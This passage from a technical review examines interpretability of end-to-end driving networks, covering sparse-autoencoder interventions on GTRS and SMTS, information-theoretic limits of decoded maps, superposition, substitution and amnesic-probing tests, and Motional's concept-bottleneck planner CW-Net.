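Motzkus and Bernhard first make a quick estimate of how much each entry affects each scoring head. They multiply the gradient of the head's output with respect to the entry by the difference between the entry's activation and its average. For example, if the output rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, and the entry's activation is 3 and its average is 1, the estimated influence is 0.4. They then test the entries with the largest estimates directly, by setting each one to its average and measuring how much the head's output changes.

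Entries that respond to a car ahead affected every head. They should influence the collision heads, and that influence was much stronger for candidate paths likely to hit the car. But one of these entries, number 58, also influenced the predicted traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the network learned a correlation, because a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a traffic light. If so, its compliance prediction might be wrong at a red light where no car is waiting, though they did not test this case.

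How active an entry is also differs from how it influences the chosen path. In one scene where the car should go straight, an entry for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active because a left turn was possible, but its contribution to the score of the chosen straight path was negative.

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve the driving by setting three entries to zero in every scene. Entry 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and entries 59 and 71 correlated closely with it.

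| Measure | Rebuilt features | Three entries removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The improvement is large, even compared with the original network's 0.524, and it required no retraining. It shows that the three entries affect the choice of path. Part of the gain comes from more cautious driving, since progress fell by 0.1 while the car left the drivable area less often and had fewer collisions. Motzkus and Bernhard call the new behaviour conservative, but they did not compare this method with removing three random entries or with a simpler way to make the car cautious, such as giving the collision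 heads more weight.

The gain may also not hold on new scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores on the NAVSIM evaluation set, but do not state which data they used to pick the three entries. If they used the same scenes, the gain is probably too high, because the selection favours entries whose removal happens to help on those scenes. Ruling this out would require choosing the entries on one set of drives and scoring the network on another.

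The repair also did not depend on understanding the entries. Motzkus and Bernhard chose entry 177 for its effect on the scoring heads and do not name a road situation that it represents. An engineer who has to approve the change would want to know when the entry is useful, because removing it everywhere also removes it from scenes where it helped.

They go too far in calling the result an improvement in closed-loop behaviour. NAVSIM takes a path planned from recorded sensor data and scores it in a short simulation. The altered network did not keep driving for minutes through traffic that reacted to it, so the test could not show, for example, whether the more cautious car gets stuck.

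### Route, speed and traffic lights in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues built a planner called SMTS for their study and trained it on 250,000 samples from the Waymo dataset. It uses only the front camera. Apart from an auxiliary head for depth, it has no decoder to show people what it has recognised. A single vector of 384 numbers, the query, initially encodes the route command and the car's last four seconds of motion. Four rounds of attention add information from the image. The planner then turns the query into 50 candidate paths, predicts the error of each and picks the path with the lowest predicted error.

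The autoencoder for the final query has a dictionary of 384 entries, of which at most 24 are active at once. The query itself has 384 numbers, so, as with GTRS, the dictionary is probably too small to undo much superposition.

Gagvani and colleagues looked for structure without labels by grouping entries that tend to be active in the same scenes. They first excluded entries that were active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes, which left 258. The grouping produced four clusters, which together contained 161 entries. One cluster was most active when the car was going straight slowly, one when it was going straight fast, one in left turns and one in right turns. A different clustering method put 94.3% of the entries in the same groups.

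They then assigned each scene to its most active cluster and gave each cluster the route command that was most common in its scenes. This recovered the correct command in 98.3% of scenes. But SMTS receives the command ("straight", "left" or "right") as three numbers at the start of the query, so the result shows only that this information was still present after the four rounds of attention and the autoencoder. The same applies to speed, which is part of the motion history the model receives.

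Most of the scenes show straight driving, which is easy to classify. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes must be straight, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often. Accuracy on turns is a better measure of how well the clusters separate the commands.

Gagvani and colleagues checked how much the entries depend on the camera at all. They took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 m/s. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in the 54,000 resulting sets of activations among the inputs:

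| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1 |
| Motion history alone | 24.0 |
| Command and history in combination | 16.9 |
| Image alone | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with command, history or both | 18.5 |

The image plays some part in about a third of the variation, so the entries do more than copy the other inputs. The remaining two thirds do not depend on the image. These shares depend on the design of the test, which compared very different histories, a stationary car and a moving one, and included many combinations that would never occur in traffic, such as a "left" command on a road without a left turn. On ordinary drives, the image could account for more or less of the variation.

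### Turning a green light red

An entry that stands for a red light should become active when the light turns red and nothing else in the scene changes. Gagvani and colleagues tested this with edited images. A language model that can process images proposed changes to the scenes, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and an image editor made them. The researchers then ran SMTS on the original and edited images with the same route command and motion history. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 had a suitable edit.

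In one scene, turning the traffic light red strongly changed a few entries, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. So SMTS responds to traffic lights, although nobody had labelled them for it. But the editor sometimes made other changes too. In one failed case, it warped the scene and deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign. An entry that changes after an edit like that might be responding to the missing cars rather than the stop sign.

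Gagvani and colleagues next raised the activation of one entry at a time, rebuilt the query and measured how the chosen path changed. Some entries had strong and regular effects. For example, raising entry 137 increased braking in all of the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Yet this entry belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, so a person who named it after its cluster would have expected it to keep the car moving.

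This mismatch is common. If an entry becomes more active when the light turns red, raising it should make the car brake harder, and if it becomes less active, raising it should reduce braking. Among the entries that responded most to the edits, the direction was right in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The size of an entry's response to the edit correlated only weakly with its effect on braking (r = 0.172), accounting for about 3% of the variation in that effect.

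Gagvani and colleagues also checked whether the entries' direct effects matched their behavior on unedited scenes. For braking, the direction matched in 56.7% of cases, meaning that entries usually active when the car brakes made it brake harder, and entries usually active when it does not brake made it brake less. For the curvature of the path, the direction matched in only 40.3% of cases, which is worse than guessing.

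One might expect some disagreement because a red light changes many entries together, and their combined effect may differ from what each does alone. The team also raised each entry in the scenes where it was already most active, not in the edited ones. Raising it further there may produce vectors that the planner never received in training. Still, the standard method names an entry after the frames that activate it, and in SMTS such a name would often misrepresent how the entry affects the car.

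### A small gain in choosing the path

Gagvani and colleagues also used the entries to correct the planner's choices. SMTS often generates a good path among its 50 candidates but picks another. They trained an adapter, a small added network, to predict the error in each candidate's score from the autoencoder's activations, the candidate path and its original score. With the corrected scores, the average distance between the chosen path and the recorded one fell by 3.44%.

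A control adapter that received the query itself instead of the activations reduced the error by 2.74%. Another control used an encoder of the same design as the autoencoder's, but trained it from random weights only to correct the scores, and reduced the error by 2.86%. Most of the gain therefore comes from adding an adapter of any kind.

The autoencoder computes its activations from the query, so any real advantage over the first control must be in usable information, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues define it. But the autoencoder centres and rescales the query before encoding it, while the first control received the raw numbers. This preprocessing alone might explain part of the difference.

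SMTS has an average error of 1.40 metres, so the adapter with the activations improves it by about five centimetres, only one centimetre more than the adapter with the raw query. Gagvani and colleagues used validation error to decide when to stop training, and they report results on the validation split. If these are the same recordings, all three percentages are probably a little too high. They acknowledge that the whole evaluation is open-loop. Nobody has yet let SMTS drive with an altered entry or a corrected score, so we don't know whether the extra centimetre would affect its driving.

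## Why does decoding recover only part of what the features encode?

Decoders leave out some of what z encodes. Chen and colleagues' map had no symbol for traffic lights, and even the best autoencoder for GTRS did not rebuild z exactly. Often the cause is that nobody gave the decoder a label for what is missing. Features in z can also overlap, so that a simple decoder cannot separate them, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can fail to fit z in ways that adding entries may not fix. Decoders also draw things that z does not contain.

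### One bit out of four

Suppose z encodes four yes-or-no facts: whether the lane ahead is occupied, whether the road is wet, whether a pedestrian is about to step out, and whether the light is about to change. The facts are independent and each is true half the time, so z holds 4 bits. The car brakes if a pedestrian is about to step out or the light is about to change, and otherwise drives on.

A perfect occupancy decoder reads the first fact from z without ever making a mistake, which recovers 1 of the 4 bits. The car brakes in three cases out of four, so the uncertainty about braking is

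H = −(0.75·log₂ 0.75 + 0.25·log₂ 0.25) = 0.811 bits.

The car brakes in three cases out of four whether or not the lane is occupied. Someone watching the decoded map therefore learns none of the 0.811 bits of information about whether the car will brake, even though the map is always correct.

| Facts decoded | Bits of z (out of 4) | Bits about braking (out of 0.811) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 0 |
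| Lane, wet road | 2 | 0 |
| Lane, wet road, pedestrian | 3 | 0.311 |
| Pedestrian, light | 2 | 0.811 |

In the third row, the decoder recovers whether a pedestrian is about to step out. If one is, the car certainly brakes. If not, braking depends entirely on the light, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. This happens in half of all cases, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, which is 0.311 bits less than without decoding. Two of the decoders in the table each recover exactly half of z, but one removes all uncertainty about braking and the other removes none.

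In real traffic, cars brake more often when the lane ahead is occupied, so an occupancy map would contain some information about braking. But the map doesn't distinguish between objects with the same label. A pedestrian waiting for a bus and one about to step off the kerb both appear only as a few cells labelled "pedestrian", even if z distinguishes them and the planner brakes for only one.

### Do perception outputs only sample the scene?

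Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) generalize this in *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*. They argue that the outputs of perception tasks such as object detection only sample the features of a scene, so a handful of these tasks cannot provide a full understanding of it. Their network, II-DSU, drives in CARLA with a camera and a laser scanner. Its z is an 8 by 8 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell. Four auxiliary heads decode z into the positions and next movements of other road users, a road map, the state of traffic lights and stop signs, and the weather. Sun and colleagues call these decoded outputs a "partial observation" of the features.

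Sun and colleagues conclude that the features contain what the heads decode, and also useful information that nobody can represent explicitly. They support this more by argument than by measurement. Their closest evidence comes from small modules, one in front of the planner and one in front of each head, that weight the 1,024 channels by their usefulness for that task. The cosine similarity between the planner's weights and each head's, where 1 means identical proportions, was 0.65 for the head that detects road users, 0.62 for the road map, 0.33 for the weather and 0.22 for lights and signs.

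A low similarity is poor evidence that the planner relies on different information from a head, because the two can weight the channels differently and still use the same facts. There is also no figure for how similar two unrelated sets of weights would be. The head for lights and signs had the lowest similarity, yet when the developers trained the network without it, the rate of red-light infractions doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

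II-DSU's latent features, z, consist of 65,536 numbers. The object and map heads together output 24 numbers for each of 65,536 pixels, so the decoded pictures are 24 times as large as the features. But the heads compute all their outputs from z, which limits what we can learn from them.

### A decoder cannot add information

Let Y be any fact about the scene, and let D(z) be the output of a decoder that receives nothing but z. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, states that

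I(Y; D(z)) ≤ I(Y; z),

where I is mutual information. To prove it, one splits the information that z and D(z) jointly hold about Y in two ways:

I(Y; z, D(z)) = I(Y; z) + I(Y; D(z) | z) = I(Y; D(z)) + I(Y; z | D(z)).

Someone who already has z learns nothing more about Y from D(z), so I(Y; D(z) | z) is zero. Rearranging gives

I(Y; z) − I(Y; D(z)) = I(Y; z | D(z)).

The right-hand side can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It also exactly equals the undecoded remainder, which is the information about Y that z adds to the decoded output. With the occupancy decoder and braking as Y, the remainder is the full 0.811 bits.

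The inequality limits what a decoder can recover, but it does not show that any decoder recovers less than that limit. A decoder that only rotates z, for example, loses nothing. For a map, we can compare sizes. Each cell of a map with four labels carries at most 2 bits, so the standard grid of 40,000 cells carries at most 80,000 bits. With 64 numbers per cell and 16 bits per number, z can store about 41 million bits. It holds less information than that, because neighbouring cells largely repeat one another and z cannot hold more about the scene than the sensors recorded. Still, z would have to be more than 99.8% redundant for the map to capture all of it.

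### When the map shows more than z holds

Some decoded maps seem to violate the inequality. Suppose a parked van hides the ground at a junction, so z encodes the junction but nothing about whether it has a pedestrian crossing. If 90% of such junctions in the training data had a crossing, cross-entropy training pushes the decoder towards a 90% probability of "crossing", and the displayed map will show one every time.

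The map is then right nine times out of ten. But it shows a crossing whether or not one exists, so it carries 0 bits about whether this junction has one, and the inequality holds. The decoder's weights, fitted to thousands of other scenes, store the fact that junctions usually have crossings. An engineer who sees the crossing on the screen could easily conclude that the driving network had detected it.

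This may be why, in one of the crashes, Chen and colleagues' decoder drew a vehicle that was straddling lanes as if it were inside its own lane. Language decoders have even more learned patterns to fill the gaps with. Hint-AD's tendency to count 10 or 20 objects probably came from its language model rather than from what was on the road.

A decoder that always draws the crossing scores 90% overall but zero on the junctions that have no crossing. Scoring those junctions separately would therefore reveal the problem that overall accuracy hides.

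### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition can explain why a probe sometimes fails on a fact it was trained to find, which missing labels cannot. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in networks small enough to draw (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). These networks compress a list of features x into a shorter vector, z = Wx, and rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀz + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and b is a learned constant. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

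Take three features and two dimensions, with b set to zero. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose three directions represent a car ahead, a red light and a pedestrian at the kerb. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, which causes interference. Each feature that is present lowers the reading for each of the others by 0.5.

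| Present | z | Readings (car, light, pedestrian) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and red light | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the car is present, ReLU removes both false readings and the decoder recovers the features perfectly. When the car and the light are present, the decoder identifies both correctly but at half strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and z is the same as for an empty road. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, but the triangle represents these combinations with only seven different vectors. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes superposition as a code that saves space by losing some information.

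Neither the planner nor any decoder can distinguish the busy junction from the empty road, because the difference is no longer in z. How much this matters depends on how often the features coincide. If the three features are independent, all three coincide in one scene out of eight when each is present half the time, but only once in a million scenes when each is present 1% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning active nearly all the time, a network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in which the network drops some features even though all are equally important and the ones it stores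 already overlap.

The driving network, not the decoder, is responsible for sacrificed features, but a decoder can also have trouble recovering features that z does hold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single number. If one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, provided they are rare. Even the best linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. In the triangle, the best linear decoder explains two thirds of each feature's variance if the three features are independent and have equal variance.

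The gap grows with k, the number of features active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of z needs a number roughly proportional to k. Superposition is therefore another reason a linear probe can miss a pedestrian that z encodes.

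Cars, lights and pedestrians tend to appear together at junctions. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks preferred to give features that occur together perpendicular directions, which do not interfere. A network merged two such features, storing little more than their sum, only when it ran out of space. A driving network that did this with "crossing ahead" and "pedestrian at the kerb" would encode that one or the other was probably present, but not which.

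These results all come from tiny networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether superposition accurately describes how networks represent information.

### What sparse dictionaries leave out

If z were a sparse sum of directions, a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary should recover nearly all of it. In language models, where researchers have tried this most thoroughly, sparse autoencoders still miss a good part of the features, even with far larger dictionaries than anyone has fitted to GTRS or SMTS.

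In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the missing part, the error e = z − ẑ, in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear regression predicted e from z with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the autoencoder, which would not be possible if the errors were random noise. Another regression predicted the squared length of the error, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. The dictionaries therefore miss particular directions and do badly on particular passages of text. Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones.

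Making the dictionary bigger helps less and less. For one layer of the larger Gemma model, Shi and colleagues give the fitted share of unexplained variance as

0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of entries. This comes to 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that the last figure extrapolates beyond the dictionaries anyone measured, so it doesn't prove that a floor exists.

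Some of the error is surely features that the dictionary has not learned yet. Engels and colleagues think these are mainly in the part of the error that is linearly predictable from z, because that part shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers, the rest stayed about constant as long as the number of active entries did not change. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, it left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the rest, and the entries it found in the rest were slightly harder to interpret. They suspect that the rest is not a sum of undiscovered directions.

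The step that picks the active entries seems to cause little of the error. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best entries in each case, the total error fell by only 3% to 5%. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) similarly found in controlled experiments that the limiting factor was the dictionary's directions.

Even an ordinary quantity such as a vehicle's heading can fit a dictionary badly. Suppose z encodes the heading θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A dictionary with eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and one active entry reconstructs a heading of exactly 45 degrees without error. For a heading halfway between two entries, the squared error is sin²(22.5°), or 15% of the squared length. Sixteen directions reduce this to 4%. The error is entirely predictable from the heading, and someone browsing the entries would find "pointing north-east" and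 "pointing east" but no entry for heading itself. Allowing two active entries would remove the error in this example, but each frame has a limited number of active entries, and every vehicle has a heading. Shi and colleagues list curved features of this kind among the possible sources of error, though curvature alone does not make an error persist in larger dictionaries.

Features may be even harder to rebuild in networks that process images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) fitted dictionaries of 8,192 entries to several encoders. With 128 active entries, the residual was 0.24 for the image half of SigLIP 2, a model that matches pictures with captions, and 0.15 for its text half. For DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, it was 0.30. Driving networks start from camera images, so they could resemble these image encoders more than they resemble Gemma, but a network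 trained to drive may discard much of the visual detail that makes general image features hard to rebuild.

### Does the missing part matter?

Most of what decoding misses may be irrelevant to driving. z may encode details that the planner does not use, such as shop fronts and cloud patterns, just as the rule in the four-fact example does not use the fact that the road is wet.

Experiments on language models give some support for this. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, built from directions that influence the model's output, and a remainder. The small component held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for another concept's component, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance,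 did this in 5% of trials. The company that built the model published these results, and nobody seems to have replicated them. In another experiment that the survey cites, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first position in the text, but a dictionary had 593 entries for it.

The missing part may also be important. When Engels and colleagues ran a language model on rebuilt vectors, both the predictable part of the error and the rest worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Shi and colleagues also report a study of an 18-layer model in which 39% of the influence between input and output passed through what a related method, with ten million entries, had failed to capture.

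So the size of the remainder is a poor guide to its importance. For the autoencoders that Motzkus and Bernhard fitted to GTRS, the share of variance explained barely predicted how the car drove. In *ReSAE* (2026), autoencoders that explained less of the variance preserved a language model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

Another answer is to build more decoders. A second decoder D₂ adds I(Y; D₂(z) | D₁(z)) to what the first revealed, and this is never negative, so each new decoder either shrinks the remainder or leaves it unchanged. In the four-fact example, four decoders recover everything. On a real road, somebody has to think of each fact and label it, and nobody did that for the ball in PARA-Drive's map. Adding decoders also doesn't show how much is left. Engineers could estimate that by training a network to rebuild z from all the decoded outputs together.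 If it reached an R² of 0.6, it could not recover the other 40% of the variance from those outputs, with all the caveats about variance that apply to autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder can also rebuild z almost completely without labels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 99.8% on test images, with a dictionary of 8,192 entries. Such a high figure can be misleading, however. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but a single direction accounted for nearly all of it. Outside that direction, they left 33% unexplained. The overall score understates this unexplained share by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − w), where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Here the factor was about 890, so w was about 99.9%.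 The aircraft study did not rescale its features to equal variance, so a few strong directions could be inflating its score as well.

Even if decoding recovered 100% of what z encodes, z would not necessarily be readable. Rotating z, for example, preserves all of its information without explaining any of it. A sparse dictionary explains more, but it can replace a few hundred unnamed numbers with thousands of unnamed entries. Those entries also may not be the features that the network uses, because the same vectors can have several sparse descriptions unless the dictionary meets certain conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly checked these conditions.

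Being able to name a dictionary's entries does not show that training found meaningful directions. Shi and colleagues report a control in which the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values while the other parts trained. A language model then described each entry and used the description to predict when the entry would be active, scoring 0.87 for the random directions and 0.90 for the trained ones.

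### Driving from the decoded output alone

Counting bits or variance does not reveal what the missing part is worth to a car. A substitution test comes closer, by taking z away and driving from the decoded output:

1. Train a planner on z and measure how well the car drives.
2. Train a second planner of similar size on D(z) alone, with the same recordings.
3. Score both on the same new routes. The drop from the first score to the second is the loss.

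In the four-fact example, a planner that receives z always makes the right decision about braking. If a planner receives only the lane map, its best strategy is to brake every time, which is right in 75% of cases, a loss of 25 percentage points. A planner that receives only the information about the pedestrian and the light loses no accuracy, even though half of z is missing. The main advantage of this test is that losing information irrelevant to driving doesn't affect the result.

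A car can drive using only a human-readable description of the scene. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes an earlier planner, ChauffeurNet, whose input was a top-down picture of the surroundings and the intended route. Modular cars similarly plan from lists of objects.

On a set of 42 CARLA routes, II-DSU scored 86.8, and another network, InterFuser, scored 79.5 when simple controllers followed its planned path. InterFuser scored 91.8 with its own hand-designed safety controller, which uses decoded outputs to correct the driving. Sun and colleagues consider the comparison with this version unfair, and add that II-DSU could have a similar controller. But the result weakens their case against explicit perception outputs, because the decoded outputs contained enough information to improve the driving score by 12 points. It doesn't show whether decoded outputs could replace the latent features,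 since InterFuser's planner still used them.

Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction via Direct BEV Feature Attention*, came closer, but for forecasting rather than planning. They started with networks that turn camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of features, then decode the grid into lines for road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings. In their view, this decoding "decimates" the information in the grid. They had separate networks forecast the next three seconds of other vehicles' motion on nuScenes. One of these, HiVT, normally receives the decoded lines and the vehicles' past positions. They replaced the lines with the undecoded features.

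| What HiVT received about the road | Average error of the best forecast (m) | Missed forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded map | 0.423 | 9.6 |
| Decoded map with its uncertainties | 0.404 | 8.2 |
| Undecoded features | 0.362 | 7.2 |

The undecoded features reduced the error by 15%. Adding the map decoder's uncertainties achieved about a third of that reduction, so part of the information lost in decoding was the decoder's confidence in its output. A second forecaster, DenseTNT, received the features in addition to the decoded lines, and its error at the end of the forecast fell by 29%.

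These percentages can reflect more than the road information that decoding loses. The grid comes from cameras and can encode other vehicles as well as the road, while the decoded map omits vehicles by design, so the features may have helped HiVT because they contained a turning wheel or a brake light. The gain also depended heavily on the mapping network. For HiVT, it was only 3% with MapTRv2, a later version of the network in the table. DenseTNT forecast worse from MapTRv2's decoded map than from the earlier version's, with an average error of 1.26 metres compared with 1.05. Some of the loss in such a test can therefore come from how well a network handles the format of its input.

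A substitution test on a driving network would compare a planner that receives the features z with one that receives the decoded map D(z). Because D(z) is computed from z, the best possible planner with z is at least as good as the best possible planner with D(z). If the car drives better from the map, the first planner was badly trained or had too few examples. The second planner should receive only the map a person would see. If it receives the full probabilities for each cell, it can brake for a 24% chance of a pedestrian in a cell that the displayed map colours as road.

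The driving score can also miss improvements in the decoder. Suppose the decoder in the four-fact example begins to report the pedestrian to the planner, as well as the lane map. The planner now has 0.311 bits of information about when to brake, but its best score is still 75%, because when there is no pedestrian it can only guess what the light will do.

A drop in driving score also does not identify what is missing. Even if the score does not drop, the original planner may not have used what the decoder displays. For example, the original planner might have reacted to the traffic light, while the second learned to stop because the cars around it were stopping. Like any driving score, the result covers only the test routes.

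## Does the car act on what the decoder shows?

PARA-Drive's planner does not use the decoded map, so the map on the screen does not affect what the car does. The map may still be a good guide to what determines the plan if the planner relies on the same information in z. But the map can also be correct when the planner uses none of the information it shows.

### A pedestrian on the map that the planner ignores

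Suppose z consists of two numbers, and the network encodes a pedestrian at the kerb by adding some multiple of the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) to z. The decoder computes u·z and displays a pedestrian when the result is above 1. In one frame z = (1, 2), so the decoder gets 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2 and correctly displays the pedestrian.

Planners A and B both receive this z. A computes its braking score with the weights (1, 0), and B with the weights (0.8, −0.6). B's weights are at right angles to u, so B's braking score doesn't change however much of u the network adds. Both cars have a perfect pedestrian display, but a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't change how B drives.

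Training can easily produce a planner like B because the decoder learns from every frame that shows a pedestrian, but the planner learns to use that information only from the much rarer frames where a pedestrian changed what the human driver did.

A probe would score equally well on both cars, so telling A from B requires an intervention, which means changing z and measuring the effect on the path. One way is to raise or zero the entries of a sparse autoencoder, but this requires an entry that corresponds to the concept. A removal test starts from a labelled concept instead.

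### Deleting a fact from the features

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed such a test for language models. Applied to a driving network, it would go as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe with weights w that reads the fact from z.
2. Subtract the part of z that lies along w, which gives z′ = z − (w·z)w/‖w‖².
3. Fit a new probe on z′ and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer.
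4. Feed the cleaned features to the planner and compare the new path with the old one.

In the example, removing u changes (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), and the decoder's result drops from 2.2 to 0. Planner A's braking score falls from 1 to −0.32, while planner B's stays at −0.4. With real features, the repetition in step 3 is necessary because z may encode the same fact along several directions.

Elazar and colleagues removed six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. BERT got 94% of the words right before any removal.

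| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right afterwards (%) | Words right after removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
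| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but they show that a probe can accurately decode information that the model doesn't use.

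The last column matters because BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing hundreds of directions badly damages them whatever those directions represent. Removing coarse parts of speech clearly does more damage than random removal. For grammatical relations, random removal is nearly as damaging, so the fall to 7.1% is poor evidence that BERT relied on them, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the important properties.

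Removing one fact can remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true value of the property back to the network as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal of grammatical relations had taken out more than intended. In a driving network, deleting the speed of the vehicle ahead would probably delete much of the car's own speed as well. An engineer could run the same check by giving the planner the true speed of the vehicle ahead and retraining its last layer. If the car then drove as before, the loss of that one fact would be enough to explain why its driving had changed.

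An unchanged path is not conclusive either. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and a planner with several layers may use a fact that z encodes nonlinearly, like the red light that was encoded in whether two numbers had the same sign. The result also depends on the test cases. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did lower its accuracy, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Similarly, a test on empty roads would suggest that a planner doesn't use information about pedestrians, so the frames have to include situations in which the fact ought to change the path.

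### A planner that receives only concepts

Another approach is to build a concept bottleneck into the network. One part of the network computes a score for each of a set of named concepts, and the planner receives only those scores.

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues built such a layer into a planner from the robotaxi company Motional and called it CW-Net, for concept-wrapper network. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, but the detailed results below come from the 2024 preprint.

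Motional's planner is not an end-to-end driving network in the full sense. A separate perception module first turns the sensor data into a symbolic description of the scene, with road users, a map and the route. The planner then works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the description into a vector h, and a generator proposes k candidate paths.
2. A second encoder combines h with each candidate path into a feature vector zᵢ.
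3. A final layer R computes a reward for each zᵢ, which estimates how much the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

CW-Net replaces R with two new layers. A concept classifier C computes concept scores such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer R′ computes the reward from these scores alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

Kenny and colleagues trained C and R′ together and froze the rest of the planner, which had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. C learned from labels for types of scenario, and R′ learned to choose the path that the original planner would have chosen. The concept training for the published version used 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

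CW-Net's new layers barely changed the driving in nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates recorded traffic. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 0.909 both with and without CW-Net when following a lane. With CW-Net, it was 0.945 rather than 0.943 when slowing from high speed, and 0.807 rather than 0.803 when starting from a standstill. All measures differed by less than 1% except two path errors from a standstill, which were slightly more than 1% lower with CW-Net.

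The concept classifier did much worse. Averaged over the concepts, its recall was 77%, meaning it flagged about three quarters of the cases where a concept applied. But its precision was 23%, so most of its flags were wrong. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.31.

| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Intersection | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
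| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Close to cyclist | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Kenny and colleagues also report a mean accuracy of 54%. For every concept with figures for accuracy, precision and recall, the accuracy is the average of the other two, to within rounding, so it does not appear to be the share of scenes classified correctly.

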